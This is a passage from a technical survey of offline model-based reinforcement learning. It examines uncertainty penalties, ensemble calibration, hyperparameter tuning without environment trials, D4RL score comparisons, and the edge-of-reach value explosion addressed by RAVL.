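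Each RWM-U member also predicts a variance, which the penalty ignores, and Singh shows why it shrinks towards zero. The code draws a random prediction μ + σε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 1, and minimises its squared error. The expected loss is

(μ − s′)² + σ²,

which is lowest at σ = 0 whatever the error of the mean. PETS's loss avoids this because it divides the squared error by σ². A penalty like MOPO's, which relies entirely on predicted variances, would be useless with such a model.

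The evidence comes from ten 20-second recordings of one robot using one gait, and the published model's training data may have included them. Singh trained no policies, so the study does not show how much the wrong scale harms policy performance in practice.

Disagreement may rank predictions by error reliably only near the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested models that predict learned features instead of physical states. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when actions resembled those of the task's policy and 0.027 when they were random.

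### Overestimated errors on familiar data

Ensembles can also overestimate their error. In *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl found that an ensemble did this for one-step predictions on held-out Hopper data. The true values were concentrated near the middle of the predicted distributions.

They suggest that each member's variance is well calibrated by itself, and that adding the spread of the means makes the total too large. The formulas for the ensemble support this. If a member learns a variance equal to its own average squared error, that variance already includes the member's distance from the ensemble's average prediction. With y as the true outcome, the total variance is then

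(1/B) Σ (μ_b − y)² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (2/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)².

The squared error of the average prediction is only (μ̄ − y)², so the total exceeds it by twice the variance of the means.

This result is consistent with Singh's because Benechehab and colleagues measured total variance one step ahead, on data from the same source as the training data, while Singh measured disagreement alone, mostly over long rollouts. Together, the two results show that an ensemble's uncertainty can be too large or too small depending on which quantity a method uses and how far ahead it predicts. A single correction factor estimated from held-out steps may therefore be wrong for the rollouts used to train the policy.

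Benechehab and colleagues propose replacing the ensemble with a single autoregressive model. It predicts the components of the next state one at a time, each conditioned on those before it:

T̂(s′|s,a) = T̂₁(s′₁|s,a) · T̂₂(s′₂|s′₁,s,a) · T̂₃(s′₃|s′₁,s′₂,s,a) · …

This helps when the components depend on one another. If a state records the sine and cosine of an angle, the sine largely determines the cosine, but an ordinary Gaussian network with a separate variance for each component treats their errors as independent.

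They measured calibration by calculating what share of the predicted distribution lay below each true value. For a calibrated model, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and a uniform one. On the medium Hopper data, the gap was 0.056 for the autoregressive model, 0.117 for a single ordinary network and 0.233 for the ensemble. They then trained policies with MOPO, using the single models' predicted standard deviations as the penalty and tuning which penalty to use for the ensemble.

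| Hopper dataset | Autoregressive model | Single ordinary network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 31.3 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| medium | 67.0 | 33.1 | 14.1 |
| medium-replay | 70.6 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| medium-expert | 64.2 | – | 32.1 |

Each of these normalized scores is the average of three runs, and the 90% confidence intervals are about ±20 for the autoregressive model on the last two datasets. The scores are for the best policy found during training, which the researchers identified by testing in the real simulator.

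The autoregressive model was less reliable over several steps. On the random data, its ten-step predictions explained 50% of the variance in the true states, compared with 94% for the ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that SAC is affected mainly by one-step errors because it learns from single steps. A more serious concern is that the training loss does not control a single network's variance away from the data, and good calibration on held-out data from the same log does not test the variance there.

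Conformal calibration corrects the scale of any error estimate. A simple version computes the ratio of true to estimated error on held-out examples, then multiplies future estimates by, say, the 90th percentile of those ratios. About 90% of new errors will then fall below the corrected estimate, whatever the distribution of the errors. *UNIQ* (2026) considers ensemble disagreement a reliable signal of unfamiliar data, but applies conformal calibration to a model-free offline method because the scale of disagreement depends on the task. However, the 90% guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A learned policy breaks this assumption, and it may disproportionately lead to the 10% of cases that the correction doesn't cover.

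### Distances as error estimates

Some methods measure how far an imagined step is from the data instead of how much an ensemble disagrees. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, join the state, action and predicted next state into one vector x and find its k-th nearest neighbour x_k in the dataset. The uncertainty is

u(s,a,s′) = log(‖x − x_k‖ + 1).

Including s′ in the distance lets SUMO detect some errors even when the state and action are close to the data. Suppose the log contains many steps in which an upright robot takes a certain action, but none in which it ends up upside down. A prediction that it does will be far from every recorded step. This distance does not depend on how any network was trained, so it can be large even when all the ensemble members make the same mistake.

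Qiao and colleagues report that SUMO estimates uncertainty more accurately than common ensemble measures and improves scores when it replaces them in MOPO and an adapted MOReL. They justify the formula as an estimate of the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the true dynamics, but because the true dynamics are unknown, they substitute the dynamics recorded in the dataset. A correct prediction in an unrecorded situation therefore gets the same uncertainty estimate as a wrong one equally far from the recorded data, so SUMO may lose the accurate but unfamiliar data that Lu and colleagues consider valuable.

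Plain distance also depends on how the state is represented. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, but a robot may need a long detour to get from one to the other. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn a distance from the dynamics model itself. Their method, GELATO, encodes each state and action as a point z, from which a decoder f predicts the next state. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, measured by how much the prediction changes along the way:

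d(z₁, z₂) = min over paths z(t) of ∫ ‖(d/dt) f(z(t))‖ dt.

The full version also accounts for changes in the predicted variance and uses an ensemble of decoders. GELATO bases its penalty on the distances to the five nearest data points.

On seven of nine D4RL datasets, GELATO had a higher return than MOPO's published result, including 1,269 against 518 on the medium Walker2d data. It did much worse on the random HalfCheetah data, with 2,560 against 4,114. Replacing the learned distance with straight-line distance between the encoded points lowered GELATO's return on eight of the nine datasets. GELATO's advantage over both MOPO and the straight-line version was clearer in simulated driving, where each dataset contained only five episodes.

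Tennenholtz and Mannor compare returns, so their results do not directly show that the learned distance tracks model error more closely. GELATO was about five times slower than using the decoder's variance. Since the distance comes from the learned model, it can inherit the model's mistakes. For example, if the model predicts that a robot can walk through a wall, the learned distance through the wall may be too short.

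### Whether ensembles help by smoothing the value function

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) proposes that ensembles help mainly by making the critic smoother, not by measuring uncertainty. Suppose the critic wrongly assigns a value of 180 to a range of leans 0.1 degrees wide, when the surrounding states are worth 100. If a single deterministic network predicts a lean in that range, the critic's next target is almost 80 too high. If an ensemble's predictions are spread evenly over a one-degree interval containing the range, only a tenth of them land in it, and the average value is 108. Training on many such targets flattens narrow peaks in the critic, most strongly where the predictions vary most.

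The paper measures the critic's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in value per unit of distance. The L in the Wasserstein version of MOPO's bound is a similar constant. If the predicted state is off by 0.1, the value can be off by up to 80 when L = 800, but only up to 5 when L = 50.

In an online test on Humanoid, MBPO learned much better policies with a probabilistic ensemble than with a single deterministic network, although their squared prediction errors were similar. The critic trained with the ensemble had a much smaller Lipschitz constant, and model errors affected its values less. This suggests that the ensemble's advantage did not come from more accurate predictions.

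The paper then smoothed the critic without an ensemble. For each training state, it searched nearby states for the one where the Q-value differed most, and penalised the difference. With this change, a single deterministic network matched or outperformed the ensemble on five MuJoCo tasks. On Humanoid, it matched the ensemble's final performance with about 60% of the environment steps. On Walker2d, training took 45 hours instead of 60.

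Two variants did less well. Limiting the critic's steepness everywhere brought little improvement on the three harder tasks, and testing random nearby states instead of the worst one was also much less effective. The paper concludes that the critic needs to be smooth mainly where the model is uncertain. An ensemble can therefore still help by identifying those places, even if it improves the policy through smoothing.

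The experiments were all online, where new data corrects the critic. In MOPO's telescoping lemma, how much a model error changes the predicted return depends on the true value function, which smoothing the critic does not change. Near the point of falling, the true value drops steeply, and a smooth critic would underestimate the danger on one side of the drop.

Smoothing was also not enough on the offline benchmarks. Unmodified MBPO generates its rollouts with an ensemble, so it should get any smoothing an ensemble provides, but its average score on D4RL was well below MOPO's. Most of MOPO's advantage must come from something else, and the main difference between the two algorithms is MOPO's uncertainty penalty. The single network in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* has no disagreement from which to calculate such a penalty, and the paper leaves this limitation to future work.

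## Choosing the strength of pessimism and comparing methods

An uncertainty penalty protects a policy from model errors only if its weight λ suits the dataset. If λ is too small, the policy exploits those errors, and if λ is too large, the policy avoids states and actions where the model is accurate. The best λ also depends on the rollout horizon k, because longer rollouts reach more unfamiliar states, and on the number of ensemble members, which changes the scale of several uncertainty measures. An online learner can try several settings and keep the best, but a hospital can't test 20 treatment policies on patients to find a good λ.

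### Tuning MOPO

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu and colleagues measured how much these settings matter. They report that MOPO's original search covered only the values 1 and 5 for both λ and k. They kept MOPO's networks and policy optimiser but searched over six uncertainty measures, weights up to 100, horizons of 1 to 50 steps and ensembles of 1 to 15 members. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones. The search took about 200 hours per dataset on one graphics card.

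On the v0 data, the average score over the twelve D4RL robot datasets rose from 34.2 to 65.2. The table shows six of them.

| Dataset | Chosen λ | Chosen k | Score with MOPO's settings | Score after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 37.28 | 42 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 39.08 | 43 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 5.28 | 14 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 2.48 | 47 | 37.6 | 65.8 |
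| HalfCheetah medium | 5.92 | 6 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| HalfCheetah random | 6.64 | 12 | 32.7 | 31.7 |

The first three rows account for 57% of the total improvement. On the medium-expert Hopper data, the search kept MOPO's uncertainty measure, the largest predicted variance, and changed only the penalty weight, the horizon and the number of ensemble members, so MOPO's failure on that dataset came largely from its settings.

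Long rollouts were often used with heavy penalties. A longer rollout gives the policy more data from its own behaviour but is also more likely to include a badly wrong prediction. The larger penalty makes the policy less likely to favour actions that rely on such predictions.

The search judged each setting by its return in the real environment, as implied by the paper's conclusion, which describes assessing agents "without querying the environment" as future work. It started with 20 random settings, so even the first stage required running many trained policies in the simulator. The 65.2 figure shows what MOPO can achieve with good settings, and an offline learner could not expect to do as well.

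Lu and colleagues also tested a single setup for all twelve datasets. It used ten ensemble members, 20-step rollouts and the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty. It adjusted λ automatically during training until the average penalty λu reached a target of 1. This fixes the penalty's size in units of reward, so an uncertainty measure with values ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight. The average score was 49.0, so the setup achieved nearly half of the full search's improvement without a search on individual datasets.

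Taking the better of two such setups for each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but identifying the better one again requires test scores. The shared setup also relied partly on the simulator, because Lu and colleagues based it on their earlier experiments with Hopper and HalfCheetah. Only Walker2d was new to it.

Wider tuning helped less on D4RL's Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand manipulates objects. On the pen-twirling task with expert data, it raised MOPO's score from 15.1 to 50.6, while the model-free method CQL scored 107.0.

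### Comparing scores on D4RL

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares the main methods on the v2 datasets. The paper's method, RAVL, applies pessimism to the critic's values instead of the model's predictions. EDAC, a model-free method, trains a similar ensemble of critics on the logged data alone. The table averages the scores over each robot's four datasets.

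| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.5 | 70.3 |
| COMBO | 59.5 | 78.9 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | 70.4 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 67.7 |
| MOBILE | 73.5 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| RAVL | 72.5 | 83.8 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| EDAC (model-free) | 65.5 | 84.7 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| CQL (model-free) | 54.6 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 61.6 |

MOBILE leads EDAC by only four points, and two thirds of that lead comes from HalfCheetah. So on this benchmark, a learned dynamics model gives little advantage over EDAC, the best model-free method in the table.

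Whether MOPO or COMBO ranks higher depends on which scores one uses. In the older comparison by Lu and colleagues, MOPO's published average was 36.7 and COMBO's was 64.1. In the v2 table, MOPO is ahead by 3.5 points. Seven of COMBO's twelve scores are identical in the two comparisons, which suggests they were carried over. All twelve of MOPO's scores differ, as they would if someone had retrained it.

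The easier Hopper data in v2 probably explain part of the rise in MOPO's scores. But MOPO's score on the medium HalfCheetah data also rose, from 42.3 to 73.0, and the wide search on v0 had reached only 45.7 there. That increase probably came from something other than the search, such as the dataset version, the code or the length of training.

The early comparison between MOPO and MOReL has the same weakness. According to Lu and colleagues, MOReL's published average of 64.4 comes from v2 data, while MOPO's 36.7 comes from v0. They also found that MOReL's code, unlike the method described in its paper, has no HALT state and appears to use a hand-written reward function instead of a learned one. They consider it unclear whether MOReL's advantage comes from its pessimistic MDP or from a better policy optimiser or dynamics model.

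Old baseline scores can exaggerate a new method's improvement over its rivals. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong et al., 2023) introduced CBOP, which weights model-based value estimates by their epistemic uncertainty and uses a lower bound on the result. Jeong et al. report improvements of 116.4% over MOPO, 23.2% over MOReL and 23.7% over COMBO. An average score of about 79.3 would give almost exactly these percentages against the published averages of 36.7 for MOPO, 64.4 for MOReL and 64.1 for COMBO. The same score would be only 13% higher than MOPO's 70.3 in the v2 table.

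Recent gains on D4RL are small. For example, MC-ETM leads MOBILE by less than a point. *VIPO* claims that its method achieves the best results on almost all tasks in D4RL and NeoRL. NeoRL is meant to resemble real applications more closely, with smaller datasets from more cautious behaviour policies. Using a second benchmark makes it less likely that a method's success depends on peculiarities of D4RL's datasets, but does not solve the tuning problem if researchers choose settings by testing policies on it too.

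### Counting the trials

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) proposes reporting how many trials in the environment a method needs. It distinguishes training one policy and deploying it without any trials from training several and testing them in the environment to choose one. Many papers choose among policies using unlimited tests but present the result as offline learning. Papers also often use different settings for each task, so Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting, and require the ranges to stay the same across datasets.

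Their protocol first trains 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the method's range. It then simulates tuning with a limited budget:

1. It picks eight of the 20 policies at random.
2. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of the eight and observes the return of a single episode. It favours policies with high average returns so far, plus a bonus for those it has tested little.
3. After each test, the protocol records the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

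Repeating this 500 times gives a curve of performance against the number of test episodes. Earlier papers usually report only the performance with unlimited testing.

More test episodes can temporarily make the choice of policy worse. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while another scores 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one episode of each, the worse policy looks better half the time. With three such erratic policies, the chance that at least one outscores the steady policy is 87.5%. It takes repeated episodes to see that their averages are lower. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor policies" when they trained the model-free method ReBRAC on medium Hopper data.

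The protocol covered nine datasets, three of them from the walking and running robots. On the other six, which involve mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth out of ten methods, and they did not beat behaviour cloning with any number of tests. The settings came from the ranges in the original papers, which had been chosen mostly for walking and running robots. Unsuitable ranges may therefore explain part of the failure, but a new application would face the same problem.

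Jackson and colleagues gave the model-based methods one advantage, access to the environment's true rule for when an episode ends. They did this to keep their results comparable with earlier work, but they call it unrealistic.

They also reimplemented the algorithms, and some of their scores on the familiar robot datasets are far below the published ones. Their average scores over the usual twelve datasets are 54.2 for MOPO, 48.4 for COMBO, 37.0 for MOReL and 69.9 for EDAC. On the medium-expert Hopper data, COMBO scored 2.8, compared with 111.1 in the table by Sims and colleagues. Differences in code or settings could explain the gap, but COMBO's published score is still not easy to reproduce.

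The choice of policy optimiser also affects performance. Jackson and colleagues built MoBRAC by combining MOPO's dynamics model with ReBRAC, which keeps the policy close to the logged actions. MoBRAC beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the remaining three.

### Choosing settings from the log alone

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data collected by other policies, so in principle it could replace the trials. A common version, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), holds the policy fixed, learns its Q-function from that data by repeated Bellman updates, and averages the values over starting states. But FQE extrapolates wherever the policy chooses actions missing from the data, the same problem that made tuning necessary.

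*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these evaluators have their own settings, which researchers usually tune online as well. It proposes TOReL, which tunes offline algorithms without any trials, and tests it on MOPO, MOReL and two model-free methods. For comparison, it also tuned ReBRAC with an online bandit, which needed a substantial number of interactions to find good settings reliably.

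A simpler approach is to rank policies by the values their own critics assign. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops to keep regular intervals, trains policies with different settings and ranks them by their average critic value at the end of training. The critics underestimated the actual returns, but this does not harm the ranking if they underestimate all policies by about the same amount.

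This approach cannot choose the penalty weight, however. With a perfect optimiser, the value that MOPO reports for a given λ is

max over π of [ J(π, M̂) − λε_u(π) ],

where ε_u(π) is the total uncertainty along the policy's rollouts. Since ε_u is never negative, this maximum can only fall or stay the same as λ grows. Choosing the setting with the highest value would therefore always select λ = 0, which is no pessimism at all. Comparing all the policies in the unpenalised model gives the same answer, because the policy trained with λ = 0 has the highest return there by construction. A useful rule needs some other information, such as the gap between real and imagined Q-values that COMBO uses.

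Another option is to build a separate model just for comparing settings. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour model, which bases its predictions on the most similar logged steps. The model only needs to identify the setting that performs best in the environment, so it could halve every return and still serve this purpose. The agent in that study continues to learn online, so it can recover from some of the consequences of a poor choice, unlike a purely offline agent.

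### Relaxing pessimism once online learning is allowed

If the agent can keep learning after deployment, it does not have to settle on one level of pessimism in advance. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this may be useful by comparing policies that favoured high predicted returns with policies that favoured low uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the data, and the most optimistic one did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed.

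The paper's method, HiP3, trains a pool of policies offline with different balances between predicted return and uncertainty. It tries to keep policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Varying λ would miss some of these. Suppose three policies have the following predicted returns and uncertainties:

| Policy | Predicted return | Uncertainty | Penalised return |
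|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90 − 10λ |
| B | 60 | 6 | 60 − 6λ |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 |

B is Pareto-optimal, but it beats A only if λ is above 7.5 and beats C only if λ is below about 1.7, so B is not the best choice for any λ. On four of the changed tasks, a pool trained with five fixed weightings averaged 62.6 after online learning, compared with 82.1 for HiP3's pool.

Once online, HiP3 uses the current state to choose a policy from the pool at every step, and continues to train that policy. It gives a bonus to policies it has rarely tried in similar states, so uncertainty now counts in a policy's favour. However, this selection rule learns only from the immediate reward. A robot lunging forward just before a fall may receive as much reward on that step as one with a stable stride.

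The table gives average normalized scores over twelve D4RL datasets after 100,000 online steps. The changed tasks have different gravity, friction, noise and rewards. Cal-QL, AWAC and PEX are model-free methods that also train offline first.

| Method | Same task as the data | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO, without offline data | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
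| AWAC | 59.6 | 44.9 |
| PEX | 54.4 | 40.3 |

MBPO, trained from scratch, beat the three pretrained model-free methods on average. Pessimism left over from offline training may have limited those methods' exploration, but MBPO's advantage could also come from its dynamics model, which usually makes learning faster. With medium-expert data and an unchanged task, however, Cal-QL averaged 104.8 over the three robots, compared with 92.9 for HiP3 and 71.9 for MBPO, so staying close to good data was the better strategy there.

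HiP3 also used some extra interaction with the environment to choose a shortlist, testing its policies on the target task before the 100,000 steps began. Using FQE on existing data to choose the shortlist instead lowered the average on the same four changed tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4. Off-policy evaluation may therefore be accurate enough to narrow down the candidates when online experience can correct the final choice. But HiP3's performance still drops at the start of online learning, which would be a serious drawback where early mistakes are harmful.

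## When the model is accurate and the methods still fail

An uncertainty penalty is meant to protect a policy from errors in the learned model, so a method that uses one should do at least as well when the model has no errors. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the D4RL simulator itself, and most scores collapsed.

### Replacing the model with the simulator

Sims and colleagues ran the test on MOBILE, which had the highest average score in their comparison. Its rollouts still started from logged states and stopped after a few steps, but every predicted state and reward was now exactly right. The table also includes RAVL, which they propose instead.

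| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
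| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average over these nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5. HalfCheetah was the exception, with almost no change on two of its three datasets. (The paper gives the same result, 72.2 ± 4.1, for both of them, so one entry may be a copying error.)

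One run can represent several methods because their penalties are all zero when a deterministic simulator replaces the ensemble. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE base their penalties on the ensemble's predicted variances or on disagreement between its members, and a deterministic simulator has neither. The penalty weight λ therefore has no effect, and the methods reduce to MBPO's procedure.

Sims and colleagues conclude that all existing methods fail in this way, but their experiment does not support so broad a claim. MOReL's penalty vanishes too, but its published version uses rollouts of up to hundreds of steps and a different policy optimiser, so a test with short rollouts is weak evidence about it. They did not run COMBO or RAMBO with the simulator. COMBO's penalty would not vanish, because it depends on how often a state-action pair appears in the log and in the rollouts. RAMBO has no fixed model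 to replace, since its adversary keeps changing the model. Even MOPO's penalty would remain in an environment with real randomness, because a perfect model would still predict some variance.

A second test, on the medium-expert Walker2d data, blended the learned model's predictions with the simulator's in different proportions. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even with λ retuned over values from 1 to 200.

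### Edge-of-reach states

Training in the simulator with short rollouts differs from ordinary online learning only in where the rollouts start and how soon they stop. MBPO truncates them to limit compounding error. The policy never takes an action from the last state of a truncated rollout, but the critic's target for the previous step still depends on that state's value.

This is harmless if other rollouts pass through the same state earlier. An edge-of-reach state is one that no rollout can reach earlier. Let ρ_{t,π}(s) be the probability that a rollout of policy π is in state s after t steps, with starting states drawn from the dataset. For deterministic dynamics and a rollout horizon of k, the state s is edge-of-reach if

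ρ_{k,π}(s) > 0 for some policy π, and

ρ_{t,π}(s) = 0 for every policy π and every t < k.

The paper's formal definition covers only steps 1 to k − 1, but its explanation also excludes states where a rollout can start. When the dynamics are random, the second condition requires the probability to be below a small threshold instead of exactly zero.

A corridor with three positions shows what goes wrong. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move right. Staying at position 0 earns a reward of 1, every other step earns nothing, and position 2 is a dead end. With γ = 0.9, the best policy stays at 0 forever and has a return of 10. If the log contains only position 0 and k = 2, the rollouts can produce four kinds of step:

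| From | Action | Reward | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | right | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | stay | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 2 |

Position 2 appears in the last column but never in the first, so the critic uses its value without ever updating it. The true value is 0, but suppose the critic's random initial weights happen to make it 20. Repeated Bellman updates then lead to

Q(1, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18,

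Q(0, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2,

Q(0, stay) = 1 + 0.9 × 16.2 ≈ 15.6.

The policy keeps moving into the dead end however long it trains, even though the model is perfect. With k = 3, some rollouts would include a step from position 2. The update for that step, Q(2) = 0 + 0.9 × Q(2), would shrink Q(2) towards 0, and the agent would learn to stay at position 0.

Sims and colleagues prove the general form of this result. An error of ε in the value of the last state, at step k, can add as much as γ^(k−t) · ε to the estimate at step t. The discount removes little of the error when rollouts are short. For k = 5 and γ = 0.99, about 95% of it can reach the first step.

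In the corridor, the error stays at a fixed size if the critic stores each value separately. A neural network does not store values separately, so raising the value of position 1 can also raise the value of position 2. Suppose the network extrapolates an upward trend and always makes position 2 worth 1.2 times as much as position 1. Each round of updates then multiplies the value of position 1 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and after 270 rounds it is about a billion times larger.

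Generalisation can also help. When states are continuous, a predicted state almost never exactly matches a logged one, so with k = 1 nearly every predicted state is strictly edge-of-reach. The critic's estimate may still be good if it has trained on steps starting from very similar states. The danger comes from predicted states with no similar starting state in the critic's training data.

### Evidence that untrained values cause the failure

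To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a two-dimensional world in which each action moves a point according to s′ = s + a. The task lasted 30 steps, but training used 10-step rollouts from a small square of starting positions. The agent again had the true dynamics.

Returns rose for the first 25 epochs of training. The policy then began to move toward states that the rollouts had not sampled, where the critic's estimates could be too high. After about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward.

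They then repeated the training but gave the critic the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This changed only 0.4% of the values used in training, and the agent learned the task. The correction is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true values, but the result is strong evidence that wrong values at these states caused the original failure.

No similar correction is available for D4RL, so the evidence there is less direct. With a learned model and no penalty, Q-values on the medium-expert Walker2d data grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward of r per step gives a discounted return of 100r, so Q-values that large would be consistent with the model only if it predicted rewards of around 10⁸ per step. The predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards. On the medium HalfCheetah data they averaged 4.89 against a true 5.01, and on the medium-replay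 Hopper data 2.37 against 2.44.

The argument also holds when the model predicts the next state wrongly. If all rewards in a model stay below 10, no policy can earn a return above 1,000 in it, however unrealistic the rollouts. Model exploitation therefore cannot explain the explosion. Some exploitation may still have occurred on a smaller scale, because critic errors of this size would hide an inflated return of a few hundred points.

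### Hallucinated values in Dyna-style planning

Research on online learning had already identified a related failure. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) study simulated states that the agent cannot reach or rarely visits. Real experience seldom corrects the values of these states, and they call such values hallucinated. They propose that planning goes wrong when it updates the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

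Their main test is BorderWorld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border of cells that the agent can never enter. The agent's model was perfect except that it let simulated steps cross into the border. All initial values were set to 1, so the border cells looked attractive.

The experiment compared forward models with predecessor models, which take a state and an action and predict the earlier state that would have led there. Planning with a predecessor model can start from a real state and update the values of simulated earlier states towards the real state's value, which keeps hallucinated values out of the targets. The three methods that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated ones all got stuck pursuing high values near the border. The two methods that avoided such updates earned much more reward.

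The pattern was less consistent on standard tasks with learned models. The three methods did worse than ordinary Q-learning on Catcher and Puddleworld, but two of them beat it on Cartpole. One of the two methods that avoided hallucinated values also did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld. The other, which combines a predecessor model with multi-step updates, did best on all three tasks when the model stayed fixed.

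In BorderWorld, the problem starts when the model wrongly predicts a state that does not exist. But an edge-of-reach state can be real, and an accurate model still leads to it. The values of reachable states are also easier to correct online, because once the agent reaches one, later rollouts can start from it and the critic learns its value. This is probably one reason MBPO works online even with single-step rollouts.

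Greater model accuracy also brings limited benefit in some online methods that do not collapse. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that use short model rollouts to calculate the critic's targets. Replacing the learned model with a perfect one made learning only marginally more efficient.

### RAVL: pessimism about values

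Reach-aware value learning (RAVL) drops the penalty on uncertain dynamics and makes the critic pessimistic instead. It trains N critics, each of which uses the lowest of their estimates in its target:

Q_n(s,a) ← r + γ · min over i of Q_i(s′, π(s′)).

The critics should roughly agree at states where they have trained, so taking the minimum changes little there. Training does not make them agree at edge-of-reach states. Critics that have never trained at position 2 of the corridor might value it at 20, 7, 1 and −4. The target for moving there is then 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, so the agent stays at position 0. If ten critics' estimates were independent Gaussian draws, the lowest would be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on average. By taking the minimum, RAVL penalizes disagreement about value without calculating a penalty explicitly.

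Critics can also share an error, just as dynamics models can. RAVL tries to prevent this with a loss term, weighted by η, that pushes the critics apart. In the two-dimensional world, the critics disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as an agent with the corrected values.

RAVL takes its critics from EDAC, a model-free method, but trains them on different data, which changes what their pessimism penalises. EDAC trains its critics on logged actions, so they disagree about any action that differs much from the log. RAVL also trains them on the policy's own actions in model rollouts. Once the policy has tried an unusual action in the model, the critics have been trained on it, so they mainly penalise edge-of-reach states. RAVL's freedom to use unusual actions may explain why it scores 78.7 on the medium HalfCheetah data, compared with 65.9 for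 EDAC.

On the nine datasets in the simulator test, RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the simulator. It used ten critics on all but one dataset. However, Sims and colleagues retuned η for the simulator runs, and η can affect scores. On the medium-replay HalfCheetah data with a learned model, scores ranged from 61.7 to 74.9 across three values of η. MOBILE had no comparable setting to retune, because λ has no effect when the penalty is zero, but a longer rollout horizon might have helped it.

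### Whether the penalties worked by accident

If short rollouts cause value explosions, MOPO and MOBILE need some protection against them to score well with a learned model. Sims and colleagues argue that the uncertainty penalty provides this protection by accident. Uncertainty about the dynamics tends to grow with distance from the data, and edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, so the penalty discourages steps towards them.

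The corridor shows how a modest penalty could prevent an explosion. Without one, each round multiplies the value of position 1 by 1.08. If the step into position 2 carries a penalty of 2, the update becomes

Q(1, right) ← 1.08 × Q(1, right) − 2.

A value of 18 now falls to 17.4 and keeps falling, but any value above 25 still grows. The penalty can therefore stop the feedback early in training, while the errors are small. If the penalty is zero because the model is perfect, the values still explode.

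As evidence, Sims and colleagues compare MOPO's penalty with the variance of RAVL's critics, which should be high at edge-of-reach states. The correlation is 0.49 on the medium-replay Hopper data, 0.43 on the medium-expert Walker2d data and 0.27 on the medium HalfCheetah data. Even at the highest correlation, a linear fit on one quantity explains only about 24% of the variance in the other. Correlation is also symmetric, so if MOPO's penalty accidentally discourages edge-of-reach states, RAVL's pessimism may accidentally discourage states where the model is wrong.

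RAVL's scores with learned models are better evidence. It nearly matches MOBILE on D4RL without a dynamics penalty, so those tasks do not require one. But this does not establish what the penalty does in methods that use it.

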